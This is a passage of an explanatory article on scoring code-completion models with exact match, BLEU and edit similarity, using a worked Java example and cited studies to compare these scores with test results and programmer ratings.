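# BLEU and exact match as measures of useful code completion

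## How are code completions scored against a reference?

Code completion is a feature of code editors that suggests code as a developer types. The developer presses Tab to insert the suggestion or keeps typing to dismiss it. For a long time, editors suggested a list of names that matched the half-typed word. Current tools run a language model over the surrounding code and can suggest anything from one token (the smallest unit of a programming language, such as a name, operator or bracket) to a whole block of statements.

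People who build these models compare many versions of them, and asking developers to judge each one would be slow and expensive, so most comparisons are done offline on stored code. A researcher hides part of a finished piece of code, asks the model to fill the gap, and compares the answer with the hidden text, called the reference. Exact match gives the completion 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short token sequences that the two share. Edit similarity counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. *Green AI* (2026) cites a systematic literature review that lists these three among the five most common metrics in the field. The other two, top-k accuracy and mean reciprocal rank, suit tools that offer a ranked list.

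Exact match, BLEU and edit similarity are surface scores: a program computes them from the text alone, and nobody compiles or runs anything.

### Making a benchmark out of finished code

*CARET* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) divides a test item into four parts: the code before the gap, the code after it, the project's other files, and the reference. The model is given some or all of the first three. Whether it is given the code after the gap matters a good deal, because developers often work in the middle of a file and the following lines can reveal the answer.

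Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, built RepoEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind. They picked Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub that had an open licence, more than 100 stars and a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should). They drew 200 random lines from each of eight projects, leaving out comments, repeated lines and lines of fewer than five tokens, which gave 1,600 items. Another 1,600 items hide a call to a function defined in the project, so the model may need a name or a parameter list from another file. All the projects dated from 2022 or later, so the models under test, which had been trained on data up to 2021, could not have memorised the answers. This protection weakens as newer models train on newer code. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud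 Model Cascading*, therefore used a later cut-off, January 2024, for their benchmark, StmtEval.

Benchmarks differ in how much code they hide. In token-level completion, the model supplies the next token or the last few tokens of a statement. In line-level completion, it supplies a line or the rest of one, and in block-level completion, one or more whole statements, such as the body of a loop. In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) hid different amounts of code in Java methods from open-source projects. At the token level, they hid the last x tokens of each n-token line, where x was a random number from 1 to n − 1 and never more than ten. They also hid particular constructs, such as the condition of an `if` or a loop, the arguments of a call, and the exception in a `catch`. At the block level, they hid the code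 between two curly brackets, but only if it contained at most two statements, which excluded 49% of the blocks. T5, a small model of that time, reproduced the hidden text exactly in 66% to 69% of the token-level items and about 30% of the blocks. Some of that drop is surely because writing more code is harder, but the scoring may also contribute, since there are more ways to write the same thing in a longer piece of code.

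Line-level completion gets the most attention here because it is used more than block-level completion. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of 599 professionals at 18 companies in which adoption was 45% for line-level completion and 16% for block-level. At Tencent, where some of these researchers work, line-level tasks make up 80% of completion requests during software maintenance.

There is less agreement on where the gap should begin and end. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware-description code, criticizes earlier benchmarks for hiding random spans of characters, because such a span can stop in the middle of an expression and developers expect complete units. It instead hides one node of each file's syntax tree. Lu and colleagues found six RepoEval targets that consisted of indentation and an opening brace, so completing them would save a developer no work. Their StmtEval hides complete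 statements, but a second version cuts each statement at a random character to imitate a developer who pauses halfway through a word. This is compatible with MHRC-Bench's criticism because only the start of the gap is random, and the gap still ends where the statement ends. The random cut shortens the average target from 17.7 tokens to 9.9, as counted by a language model's tokenizer, which often splits a name into several pieces.

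Whole functions usually need to be tested rather than compared with a reference. Zhang and colleagues included 373 function bodies in RepoEval and judged them by running the projects' unit tests. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) divides five mainstream completion benchmarks by scoring method: CrossCodeEval, CrossCodeLongEval and RepoEval use similarity to the reference, while SAFIM and ExecRepoBench use tests, although RepoEval also uses tests for its function bodies. Tests are harder to apply to a fragment because, as *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) points out, code in the middle of completion is unfinished, and the file may not parse even after a perfect prediction.

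### Exact match, and a line of Java

Suppose a Java method has to report whether a list called `items` is empty, and the developer wrote this:

```java
return items.size() == 0;
```

The line has nine tokens: `return`, `items`, `.`, `size`, `(`, `)`, `==`, `0` and `;`. A benchmark hides the line, and three models each generate a completion.

- A: `return items.isEmpty();`
- B: `return items.size() != 0;`
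- C: `return items.size()`

A does the same as the reference. For an ordinary Java list, `isEmpty()` is true exactly when the size is zero, and if `items` is null, both versions fail with the same error. B returns the opposite of what the reference returns. C is the reference without its last three tokens, and it does not compile.

All three score 0 on exact match. A benchmark's score is the share of items that score 1, and Ciniselli and colleagues call an exact match a "perfect prediction". Studies differ somewhat in what they count as identical. Many ignore differences in spacing. Wang and colleagues compare only the first generated line that is not a comment, so errors after that line don't lower the score. In *Learning Deep Semantics for Test Completion*, Nie, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) replaced every quoted string in their Java data with the same placeholder before training and scoring,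 so a completion could match without the model producing the text of an error message. A would still score 0 under any of these conventions.

### BLEU

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to judge machine translation cheaply. It is based on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) sets out the calculation, which can be applied to code by using tokens in place of words.

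BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the fraction of the completion's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, called clipping, the completion `return return return` would have a 1-gram precision of 3/3 against the Java line above instead of 1/3.

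Precision alone would reward a model for writing very little, since a single safe token can match completely. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the completion, c, and the length of the reference, r. The usual form, BLEU-4, is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by this penalty:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right) = BP \cdot \sqrt[4]{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4}$$

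$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

BLEU doesn't need a separate penalty for completions that are too long, because their extra n-grams already lower the precisions. The counts for the three Java completions are as follows.

| Completion | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `return items.isEmpty();` | 6/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0.75 | 0 |
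| B: `return items.size() != 0;` | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| C: `return items.size()` | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

A has only one token that the reference lacks, `isEmpty`, but it is the fourth of seven, so every 4-gram in A contains it and the 4-gram precision is 0. BLEU uses the geometric mean of the n-gram precisions, so A scores 0 even though its other six tokens match. B also has one token that the reference lacks, `!=`, but it is the seventh of nine, so three 4-grams still match. C consists entirely of text from the reference, so only the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 9/6), or 0.61, lowers its score.

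Many researchers smooth the counts to avoid these zeros. Nie and colleagues use a method by Lin and Och that adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for 2-grams and longer. A then gets 0.32, B gets 0.70 and C stays at 0.61. Another common method replaces the zero count with a small number such as 0.1, which gives A only 0.16. With either method, A, the equivalent completion, still scores far below the one with the opposite meaning.

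The original BLEU produced fewer zeros because it was designed to score a whole test set. Papineni and colleagues add up the clipped counts across the set before dividing, and they compute the brevity penalty across the set too. If the three Java completions were a test set, the pooled score would be 0.51, while the average of their separate scores is 0.42. Both methods are legitimate and papers use both, so a BLEU of 40 in one study and 45 in another may differ only because of the averaging. The score also depends on how the code is split into tokens. Nie and colleagues count the pieces of words that their model works with, and a tokenizer that splits `isEmpty` into `is` and `Empty` would give A eight tokens and different fractions.

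A more basic difference between translation and code completion is the number of references. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, starts by observing that a sentence has many correct translations and no single gold standard. BLEU was meant to handle this by comparing the output with several human translations, each free to use different words. Papineni writes that with a single gold standard, the older word error rate would have been sufficient. That rate counts word edits, so it is closely related to edit similarity. A completion benchmark normally has one reference, because the developer wrote the line once. If the benchmark also listed `return items.isEmpty();` as an answer, A would score 1 on both BLEU and exact match.

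BLEU can rank whole systems well even with a single reference. Papineni and colleagues used one reference for their Arabic, French and Spanish tests, and for Arabic they still found a correlation of 0.98 with human judgments. That correlation was based on five translators, two of them human, and a collection of about 5,000 words. Many lucky and unlucky word choices can average out over that much text, so the result doesn't justify trusting the score of one sentence, let alone one line of code.

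### Edit similarity

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Edit similarity divides that distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(\text{completion},\ \text{reference})}{\max(\text{length of completion},\ \text{length of reference})}$$

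Edits can be counted in tokens, as in the study by Ciniselli and colleagues, or in characters, as in *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for models of code. Turning A into the reference takes three token edits against a length of nine: replacing `isEmpty` with `size`, inserting `==`, and inserting `0`. B needs one substitution, and C needs three insertions.

| Completion | Token edits | Similarity in tokens | Similarity in characters |
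|---|---|---|---|
| A: `return items.isEmpty();` | 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| B: `return items.size() != 0;` | 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| C: `return items.size()` | 3 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The equivalent line and the unfinished one have the same token score, but the unfinished one has a higher character score because `isEmpty` is a long word and `== 0;` is short. B scores highest on both measures, although the one character that differs from the reference reverses the meaning. Since that is only one character out of 25, B's character score of 0.96 is about as high as a completion of this length can get without being identical.

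*CodeXGLUE* calls edit similarity critical for code completion because it measures how much effort a developer needs to correct an error. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), which describes a completion tool for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, gives a similar reason: developers often accept a suggestion that is only roughly right and then fix it. In its example, the model suggests a call to create an `AdamOptimizer` where the developer had used a `GradientDescentOptimizer`. The call has the right structure and the developer can change the name, but exact match would count the suggestion as a failure. In the tool's logs, accepted suggestions averaged 25 characters, the length of the Java line above, and a quarter were longer than 45.

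However, edit distance measures the effort of turning the prediction into the reference, which the developer may not need to do. A developer who doesn't mind `isEmpty()` needs no edits after accepting A, so the three edits in the table would never happen. To handle output that runs on too long, *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* reports two distances, one for the full prediction and one for only the opening part that comes closest to the reference, as if the developer had kept that part and deleted the rest. If a model writes the hidden line perfectly and then adds three unwanted lines, the first distance is large and the second is zero.

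The same output can look good or bad depending on which score is used. Nie and colleagues had their model write the next statement in thousands of Java test methods. Its statements scored 18 out of 100 on exact match, 42 on BLEU and 63 on edit similarity.

### Spans too short for BLEU

BLEU-4 needs at least four consecutive tokens, and many completions are shorter than that. A developer who has typed `catch (` in a Java program may want only `IOException io`, which is two tokens. It contains no 3-grams or 4-grams, so two of the four precisions are 0 divided by 0. Ciniselli and colleagues note that BLEU-4 cannot be computed for targets of fewer than four tokens, so they also report BLEU-1, BLEU-2 and BLEU-3, each only for the predictions long enough to allow it. Their own method of hiding code produces such short targets fairly often. In a line of nine tokens, they hide between one and eight,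 and if each number is equally likely, three in eight targets are too short for BLEU-4.

*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) describes exact match as a lower limit on the other metrics, because they reach their highest values whenever exact match is 1. This holds for the whole functions in Naik's data, but it can fail for very short completions. `IOException io` has only two tokens, so it contains no three- or four-token sequences, and the BLEU-4 fractions for those lengths are 0/0. Depending on how the program handles these empty fractions, a perfect prediction may get a score of 1, a score of 0 or no score at all. Smoothing can also give a wrong completion a high score. `SQLException io` catches the wrong kind of error and has only one of its two tokens right, but the add-one formula, applied literally, turns the two empty fractions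 into 1/1 and gives a BLEU-4 of 0.71.

Just above the limit, the score is defined, but a single token can change it sharply. When the completion and reference both have four tokens, there is only one 4-gram, so unsmoothed BLEU-4 is either 1 or 0, the same as exact match. Up to seven tokens, one wrong token in the middle reduces the score to zero, as happened with A.

### Matching, equivalent, correct, useful

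A surface score measures how closely a completion matches the reference text. Readers of these scores usually want to know one of three other things.

A completion is semantically equivalent to the reference if it behaves the same on every input that can occur in that program. Completion A is equivalent even though it doesn't match the reference. Its equivalence depends on the rest of the program. If `items` belonged to a custom class whose `isEmpty()` method had a bug, the same completion would no longer be equivalent.

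Code is functionally correct if it does what the task requires, and the reference may not. Suppose the Java line belongs to a method named `hasItems` and the developer wrote it incorrectly. Then the reference and A are wrong in the same way, and B, which has the opposite meaning, is correct. Ciniselli and colleagues write of "the reference (correct) code", which is probably accurate for most lines in a well-kept project but assumes that the developer made no mistake. Nie and colleagues note that a prediction can be correct without matching the developer's statement, so they also report how many of their model's statements compile and run. They warn that these figures overestimate correctness, because code can run without failing and still make no sense.

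Usefulness is the benefit to the developer, such as spending less time or effort to reach code they are content to keep. C is neither equivalent nor correct, but it may save a developer some typing, with only `== 0;` left to add. Naik calls this editing effort and treats it separately from correctness, because code that fails its tests can still reduce the work. A correct completion can be useless if it arrives after the developer has typed the line.

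In practice, researchers often use one number to measure several of these. Wang and colleagues treat a match with the reference line as a reasonable proxy for correctness because, they argue, a single statement has far fewer equivalent forms than a function body. Lu and colleagues use the same comparison to simulate what a user would do. Their system shows a completion from a small, fast model on the developer's machine and calls a large model in the cloud if the developer rejects it. The experiment involved no developers, so they counted a completion as accepted if it was identical to the reference and as rejected otherwise. The simulated developer therefore always rejects `return items.isEmpty();` and waits for the large model. If many real developers would accept such a line, the system would save more time than reported.

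## How often is a "wrong" completion equivalent to what the developer wrote?

Exact match rejects lines like `return items.isEmpty();`, and how much that matters depends on how common they are. Call a completion that differs from the reference a mismatch, and let e be the share of mismatches that are semantically equivalent. If EM is the exact-match score, the share of all completions that behave like the reference is:

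$$EM + (1 - EM)\cdot e$$

With an exact-match score of 40% and e at 3%, the share is 42%. With e at 50%, it is 70%.

Researchers who read mismatches one by one have found 1.5% to 6% of them equivalent to the developer's code. When other researchers ran the completed code, about two-thirds of the mismatches from good models ran without error or passed their tests. The second figure is higher partly because passing a test is easier than being equivalent, and partly because these researchers used much better models.

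### Reading mismatches by hand

Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) made the largest count of "wrong" completions that were equivalent to the developer's code, in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of BERT Models for Code Completion*. This forerunner of the T5 study described above hid code in the same ways but used RoBERTa, which did much worse. RoBERTa reproduced 39% to 58% of the token-level items and only 7% to 9% of the blocks. The twelve test sets covered general Java projects and Android apps, three sizes of gap, and two versions of the code, the original and one in which a tool had replaced most names with placeholders such as `VAR_1`.

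One author judged 100 mismatches from each set, and a second author rechecked those the first had marked as equivalent. They found that 35 of the 1,200 mismatches, or 2.9%, were equivalent to the developer's code. In one, the developer had written `return bitmap;` and the model wrote `{return bitmap;}`. The researchers concluded that exact match gave "a precise assessment" of the model's performance.

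This seems fair for most of their results. The token-level score on ordinary Java was 38.9%, and counting 3% of the mismatches as correct would raise it to about 41%. For blocks, though, the same correction would raise the score by nearly a third, from 8.7% to about 11%. The count is also more likely to be too low than too high, because the second author could strike out cases that the first had wrongly accepted but did not look for cases that the first had missed. Equivalent lines are also harder to recognize when placeholders have replaced the names.

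In the later T5 study, Ciniselli and colleagues read 200 mismatches from the predictions in which the model was most confident, and found that three were equivalent to what the developer wrote. In all three, the developer had put unnecessary brackets around an expression, as in `(entry);`, and the model had left them out. The sample was narrow, because 90% of predictions at that level of confidence matched the reference, so by their figures it represents only about a tenth of the model's errors. The predictions were also short, with the matching ones averaging three tokens, which left few other ways to write the same code.

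They added that several of the wrong predictions might still speed up the work, for example when all but one of the arguments in a call are right, and that only a study with developers could show whether they do. In discussing threats to validity, they also concede that it is difficult to evaluate how useful equivalent or imperfect predictions are, and they give some examples instead. This is compatible with the earlier conclusion about precision, which was about behaviour rather than usefulness.

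In *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied single lines that depend on functions defined elsewhere in the same project. They read 50 mismatches and found that three were equivalent to the developer's code. In the one they print, the developer wrote `convert_to_task(task, debug_enabled=self.debug_enabled)` and the model wrote `convert_to_task(task, self.debug_enabled)`, leaving out the argument's name. Python allows both forms, and `debug_enabled` is the function's second parameter, so the calls do the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that exact match may underestimate a model, but they keep it because few of the mismatches were equivalent and reading them on a large scale would take a lot of work.

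The task makes real errors likely, since a model can hardly guess the name of a function it has never seen. In a separate test on 50 lines from new projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most advanced models at the time, matched none of them when it saw only the current file. If few of the wrong completions on such lines are equivalent to the developer's code, that is weak evidence about easier lines.

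| Sample | Mismatches read | Equivalent | Share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciniselli and colleagues, RoBERTa | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% | 2–4% |
| Ciniselli and colleagues, T5, most confident errors | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5–4% |
| Deng and colleagues, single lines | 50 | 3 | 6% | 2–16% |

The intervals overlap, so the three samples could all have the same underlying rate of around 3%. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for equivalent completions that a reader of the samples overlooked.

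Deng and colleagues also report a score that indicates how many pairs are nearly identical. It compares the identifiers in the two lines (the names of variables, functions and so on) and ignores operators and punctuation. On their Python benchmark, one of their models got all the identifiers right in 36% of cases but matched the full text in only 30%, so about 9% of its mismatches had the same identifiers as the reference. This group would include lines with extra brackets, but also `return items.size() != 0;`, which means the opposite of its reference.

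### Where the 3% comes from

The figure of 35 out of 1,200 is an average over four bands of mismatches, weighted equally regardless of how many mismatches each band contained. Ciniselli and colleagues sorted the mismatches into these bands by edit distance (1 minus the token-level edit similarity) and drew 25 from each band in every test set. Of the 35 equivalent cases, 33 had a distance below 0.25. The rate was therefore 33 out of 300, or 11%, in that band and 2 out of 900, or 0.2%, in the other three combined.

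The rate among all mismatches depends on how they spread over the bands. If w is the share that falls in the nearest one, then:

$$e \approx 0.11\,w + 0.002\,(1 - w)$$

If a tenth of all mismatches are in the nearest band, e is 1.3%. If a quarter are, e is 2.9%, the published figure, and if half are, e is 5.6%. In any case, e can't be more than 11%.

The published averages give a rough idea of w. For token-level completion of ordinary Java, the average distance was 0.35. If that average includes the 39% of predictions that matched, which had a distance of 0, the mismatches averaged about 0.57. For the other eleven test sets, the same calculation gives about 0.5 to 0.75. A sample with equal numbers in the four bands would average about 0.5, so RoBERTa's errors were, if anything, further from the reference than the ones the researchers read. This suggests that the true rate was 3% or less,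 but the average isn't enough to confirm it. If half the mismatches were at 0.1 and half at 1.0, the average would be 0.55 and e would still be 5.6%.

A small change can also put a short completion in a farther band. Changing one token out of four gives a distance of 0.25, so a mismatch can be in the nearest band only if at least one of the two texts has five or more tokens. `return items.isEmpty();` is at a distance of 0.33 from its reference. The study's example, `{return bitmap;}`, adds two tokens to a three-token text, which gives a distance of 0.40, so it seems to be one of the two exceptions.

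Nearly all of RoBERTa's completions at such distances were wrong, but there is no reason to assume the same of a better model. On Java blocks, T5's mismatches were already closer to the reference, at an average distance of about 0.45 compared with 0.59 for RoBERTa. The 11% and 0.2% figures therefore describe one weak model and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### Kinds of equivalent completion

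The examples these researchers print are mostly trivial, but equivalent code can look very different from the reference. The table lists six kinds of equivalence, ordered roughly by how much you need to know about the program to recognise them. The first two rows use examples from the Ciniselli studies, and the third uses the one from Deng and colleagues.

| Kind | Reference | Completion | Equivalent when |
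|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets and formatting | `return (x+1);` | `return x+1;` | Always |
| Literals | `return 0;` | `return 0x0;` | Always |
| Argument style | `convert_to_task(task, debug_enabled=self.debug_enabled)` | `convert_to_task(task, self.debug_enabled)` | `debug_enabled` is the second parameter |
| API synonyms | `items.size() == 0` | `items.isEmpty()` | The class defines both methods consistently |
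| Reordering | `a > 0 && b > 0` | `b > 0 && a > 0` | Neither comparison can fail or change anything |
| Different algorithm | `sum(range(n + 1))` | `n * (n + 1) // 2` | n is a whole number and not negative |

Reordering is harmless in the table, but it isn't always safe. Reversing `items != null && items.isEmpty()` would make the program crash whenever `items` is null, because `items.isEmpty()` would run before the null check.

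Software that parses both versions can recognise extra brackets, but confirming the equivalences in the last row takes testing or a proof. A person can see in a second that brackets are redundant but needs much longer to check that a formula gives the same result as a loop, especially with 1,200 cases to get through. So the hand counts probably missed more cases in the lower rows than in the upper ones.

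### Running the completed code

If a benchmark has unit tests, the gap between exact match and pass@1 gives a second estimate of how often a "wrong" completion is equivalent, one that doesn't depend on a reader's judgment. The two scores have to come from the same completions, and most benchmarks use only one of them.

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) reports both for HumanEval-Infilling, a set of short Python functions with tests. One version of the benchmark hides a single line (1,033 items), and the other hides several consecutive lines (5,815 items). The model, DiffuCoder, fills in a row of blanks and can use the code on both sides of the gap. The last column below assumes that every completion that matches the reference also passes the tests.

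| Hidden code and model | Exact match | Pass@1 | Gap in points | Mismatches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, original model | 79.2% | 93.6% | 14.4 | 69% |
| One line, after further training | 84.2% | 94.6% | 10.4 | 66% |
| Several lines, after further training | 37.3% | 61.9% | 24.6 | 39% |

In the first row, 149 of the 215 mismatches (69%) passed, more than twenty times the 3% that Ciniselli and colleagues found by hand.

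However, passing the tests is a weaker condition than equivalence. Tests cover a limited number of inputs. If the developer wrote `if n > 0:` and the model writes `if n >= 0:`, the two behave differently only when n is 0, and the tests may not cover that case. Some lines don't affect what the tests check at all. For instance, if a line only makes a function faster, almost any code that runs could replace it and still pass. An equivalent completion will pass whenever the reference does, so the 69% is an upper limit on the equivalent share for this model and benchmark, and the true value could be well below it.

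The model was also given exactly as many blanks as the reference has tokens, which makes it harder to produce an equivalent line of a different length. For example, `return items.isEmpty();` is two tokens shorter than its reference. Without a fixed length, a model could produce more equivalent rewordings but also more mistakes, so the effect on the share of "wrong" completions that are equivalent is unclear.

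In the same experiments, some completions matched the reference but failed the tests, because the comparison ignored spaces and line breaks at both ends of the text. When the original model was given the code before and after the gap in a chat message and wrote the missing line at the end, exact match was 31.9% but pass@1 was only 17.7%. Of the completions that matched, 175 failed. In 156 of them a line break was missing at the end, which often joined the completion to the next line of the program, and in the other 19 only the indentation was wrong. Indentation is part of the meaning of a Python program, so ignoring spaces isn't always safe. In the ordinary arrangement, where the blanks were in the gap itself, no match failed its tests.

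The gap is smaller in a related task, writing queries that search a program's code for particular structures. *Less Is More* (2026) tested a language model with 72 billion parameters on this task. The model's queries matched the reference text in 26.7% of cases but returned the same result in 43.3%, so about 23% of the mismatched queries still returned the right result. The gap shrank when the model instead filled in a structured specification, which a program then converted into a query in one fixed way. When there is only one way to write a query, there are no rewordings for exact match to reject. As with tests, two queries that return the same result on one program may return different results on another.

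### Better models and longer gaps

It may seem contradictory that e is 3% for one model and up to 69% for another. But e compares equivalent completions with real errors, so it rises when a model makes fewer errors, even if the model rewords code no more often than before. Let c be the share of all completions that are right, and v the share of those right completions that differ from the reference in their text. Then:

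$$e = \frac{v\,c}{1 - c + v\,c}$$

Suppose v, the share of correct completions that are worded differently from the developer's code, is 5%. If a weak model is right 40% of the time, 2 completions in 100 are reworded and 60 are wrong, so e, the share of completions failing exact match that are equivalent to the developer's code, is about 3%. For a strong model that is right 90% of the time, 4.5 in 100 are reworded and 10 are wrong, so e is about 31%. The hand count puts RoBERTa's v between 4% and 5% for token-level Java, so its low e is about what we would expect from a weak model that rewords a little.

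*Delulu* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) provides data that fit this explanation. Its benchmark has 1,951 items in seven programming languages and targets places where a model might invent something, such as a method or library that doesn't exist. The paper reports exact match and pass@1 for six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The last two columns are calculated from those scores and are approximate, because exact match was computed on all the items and pass@1 on the 950 distinct gaps among them.

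| Model size (parameters) | Exact match | Pass@1 | Mismatches that pass (e) | Passing completions that differ (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.8% | 43.6% | 27% | 48% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.8% | 64.7% | 43% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 40.2% | 71.1% | 52% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 44.0% | 76.7% | 58% | 43% |
| 14 billion | 46.2% | 81.5% | 66% | 43% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 84.5% | 66% | 36% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the share of mismatches that pass (e) more than doubles, while v stays about the same or falls slightly. e rises because the models make fewer errors, not because they reword more.

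These shares are much too high as estimates of equivalence. "Pass" here only means that the completed file compiles or parses and then runs without an error; no unit tests check what it does. `return items.size() != 0;` would pass. Erfanian and colleagues deliberately left out logic errors, because checking for them would have required project-specific tests or human judges. They also compare the texts byte for byte, so even an extra space is a mismatch. Some models kept writing past the end of the developer's code, and such a completion can fail exact match but still run. The table is good evidence of how e changes with model quality, but not of how large e is.

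Longer gaps should increase v. If each line had a 5% chance of being correct but written differently, and the lines were independent, 40% of correct ten-line completions would differ from the reference. The HumanEval-Infilling results are consistent with this. After further training, 11% of DiffuCoder's passing single-line completions differed from the reference, compared with 40% of its passing multi-line completions.

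In the same results, e fell from 66% for single-line completions to 39% for multi-line ones, because failures increased with length faster than rewordings did. Of the single-line completions, 5% failed their tests, compared with 38% of the multi-line ones. A mismatch on a long gap was therefore more likely to be a real error, even though exact match rejected a larger share of the working code there. For a model that rarely failed on long gaps, e would rise with length, but this is an inference from the formula, and no one has measured it here.

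A reader can use e to judge whether a particular mismatch is likely to be wrong, and v to see how much working code a benchmark rejects. Ciniselli and colleagues reported a low e for a model that was usually wrong, so their result gives little indication of how much correct code exact match would reject from a model that is usually right.

The results for single lines are closer to everyday use than those for longer gaps. *Codev-Bench* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) analysed usage data from a commercial completion tool and found that 49% of completions filled a whole line and 32% part of one. On HumanEval-Infilling, exact match rejected 11% to 15% of the single lines that passed their tests. Some of the lines that passed will not have been equivalent to the original. Code in a large project may also allow more or less rewording than these small functions.

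## Do surface scores agree with tests and with programmers' ratings of quality?

Researchers use surface scores to judge single outputs and to rank models. For example, they may take a BLEU of 0.9 to mean that a completion is probably right, or conclude that model X is better than model Y because X averages 45 over a thousand items and Y averages 40. As in translation, a score can be poor for judging single outputs and still be good enough for ranking models.

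BLEU is a poor guide to whether a single output works. It usually ranks models correctly if they are far apart in quality and write in a similar style, but it can be badly wrong if one of them writes differently from the people who wrote the references. Most of the evidence comes from models that write code from a description or translate it from another programming language, and only some of it applies to completion inside a file.

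### Judging a single output

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the early versions of the Copilot assistant, and compared BLEU with test results. The researchers wrote 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, had Codex generate many solutions, and computed the BLEU of each one against a reference solution. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the scores of the solutions that passed and those that failed. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and solutions that failed often had a higher BLEU than ones that passed.

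The Codex comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Codex solved only 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and the researchers gave no overall figure for how much the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions overlapped. Other groups were getting similar results at the time. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) cites work from 2019 in which BLEU failed to track correctness and work from 2021 in which the two were inversely correlated. It reports that most evaluations of code generation since then have relied on tests.

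In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent use of BLEU, in decompiling, which means turning machine code back into a higher-level language. They generated 1,024 random C programs and compiled them. A language model from Meta then translated the machine code into an intermediate language, which they compiled again. For each program, this gave them two listings of machine code to compare with BLEU and two versions to run. Each version prints a checksum, a number computed from its intermediate results, so a different checksum means the behaviour has changed.

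BLEU was almost no help in telling right translations from wrong ones. When the programs were compiled without optimisation, the 338 right and 228 wrong translations both averaged a BLEU-4 score of 0.77, and the correlation between score and correctness was −0.03, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With full optimisation, the averages were 0.60 for right translations and 0.57 for wrong ones, and the correlation was 0.18. Translations scoring above 0.9 frequently failed, and ones scoring below 0.7 often succeeded.

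Both errors resemble those in the Java example. In a long listing, one wrong instruction barely changes the n-gram counts, just as `!=` barely changed the score of completion B. An optimising compiler can also rewrite a correct translation until it shares little text with the original, so the translation gets a low score, as completion A did.

Random programs in machine code are very different from a line that a developer is typing. The researchers could also score only the translations that compiled, which excluded the worst ones. BLEU therefore had to distinguish correct translations from nearly correct ones, which is harder than distinguishing correct translations from nonsense.

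Agreement was better in an older study whose translations varied more in quality. For *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019), Tran, Tran and colleagues had three models translate Java methods into C#. A developer with more than eight years of experience rated 375 translations from each model by comparing them with the C# written by the projects' programmers. A 4 meant that the translation did the same thing as the programmers' version. Lower ratings depended on whether the developer would be willing to fix and reuse the translation, and a 0 meant that it would be better to rewrite the code. The correlation between these ratings and BLEU was 0.52, 0.57 and 0.66 for the three models.

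Even with a correlation of that size, BLEU can be far off for individual translations. For one model, translations with a BLEU of about 0.75 had ratings from 1 to 4. One translation with the top rating had a BLEU of 0.4. It used a `for` loop with a counter where the reference used a `foreach` loop. Another translation had a BLEU of 0.67 but didn't compile, because the model had put an opening brace in the wrong place.

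One person gave all the ratings, on a scale that measures equivalence at the top and usefulness below it. Still, the contrast with *Beyond BLEU* makes sense, because the translation models of 2019 produced everything from perfect copies to broken fragments, which BLEU can distinguish. Current models rarely produce broken fragments when they complete ordinary code, so judging a completion with BLEU today is probably closer to the situation in which BLEU failed.

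Tran and colleagues also showed that two sets of outputs can have the same BLEU but very different quality. BLEU counts matching n-grams but ignores where in the text they occur. The researchers rearranged pieces of each method in one model's output without changing its BLEU, and the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.62. No real model shuffles its code like this, so the experiment doesn't show how often BLEU misses a large difference between models in practice.

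### Why an unreliable score can still rank models

Suppose that correct outputs have an average BLEU of 0.50 and wrong ones an average of 0.40, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. A randomly chosen correct output would then score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

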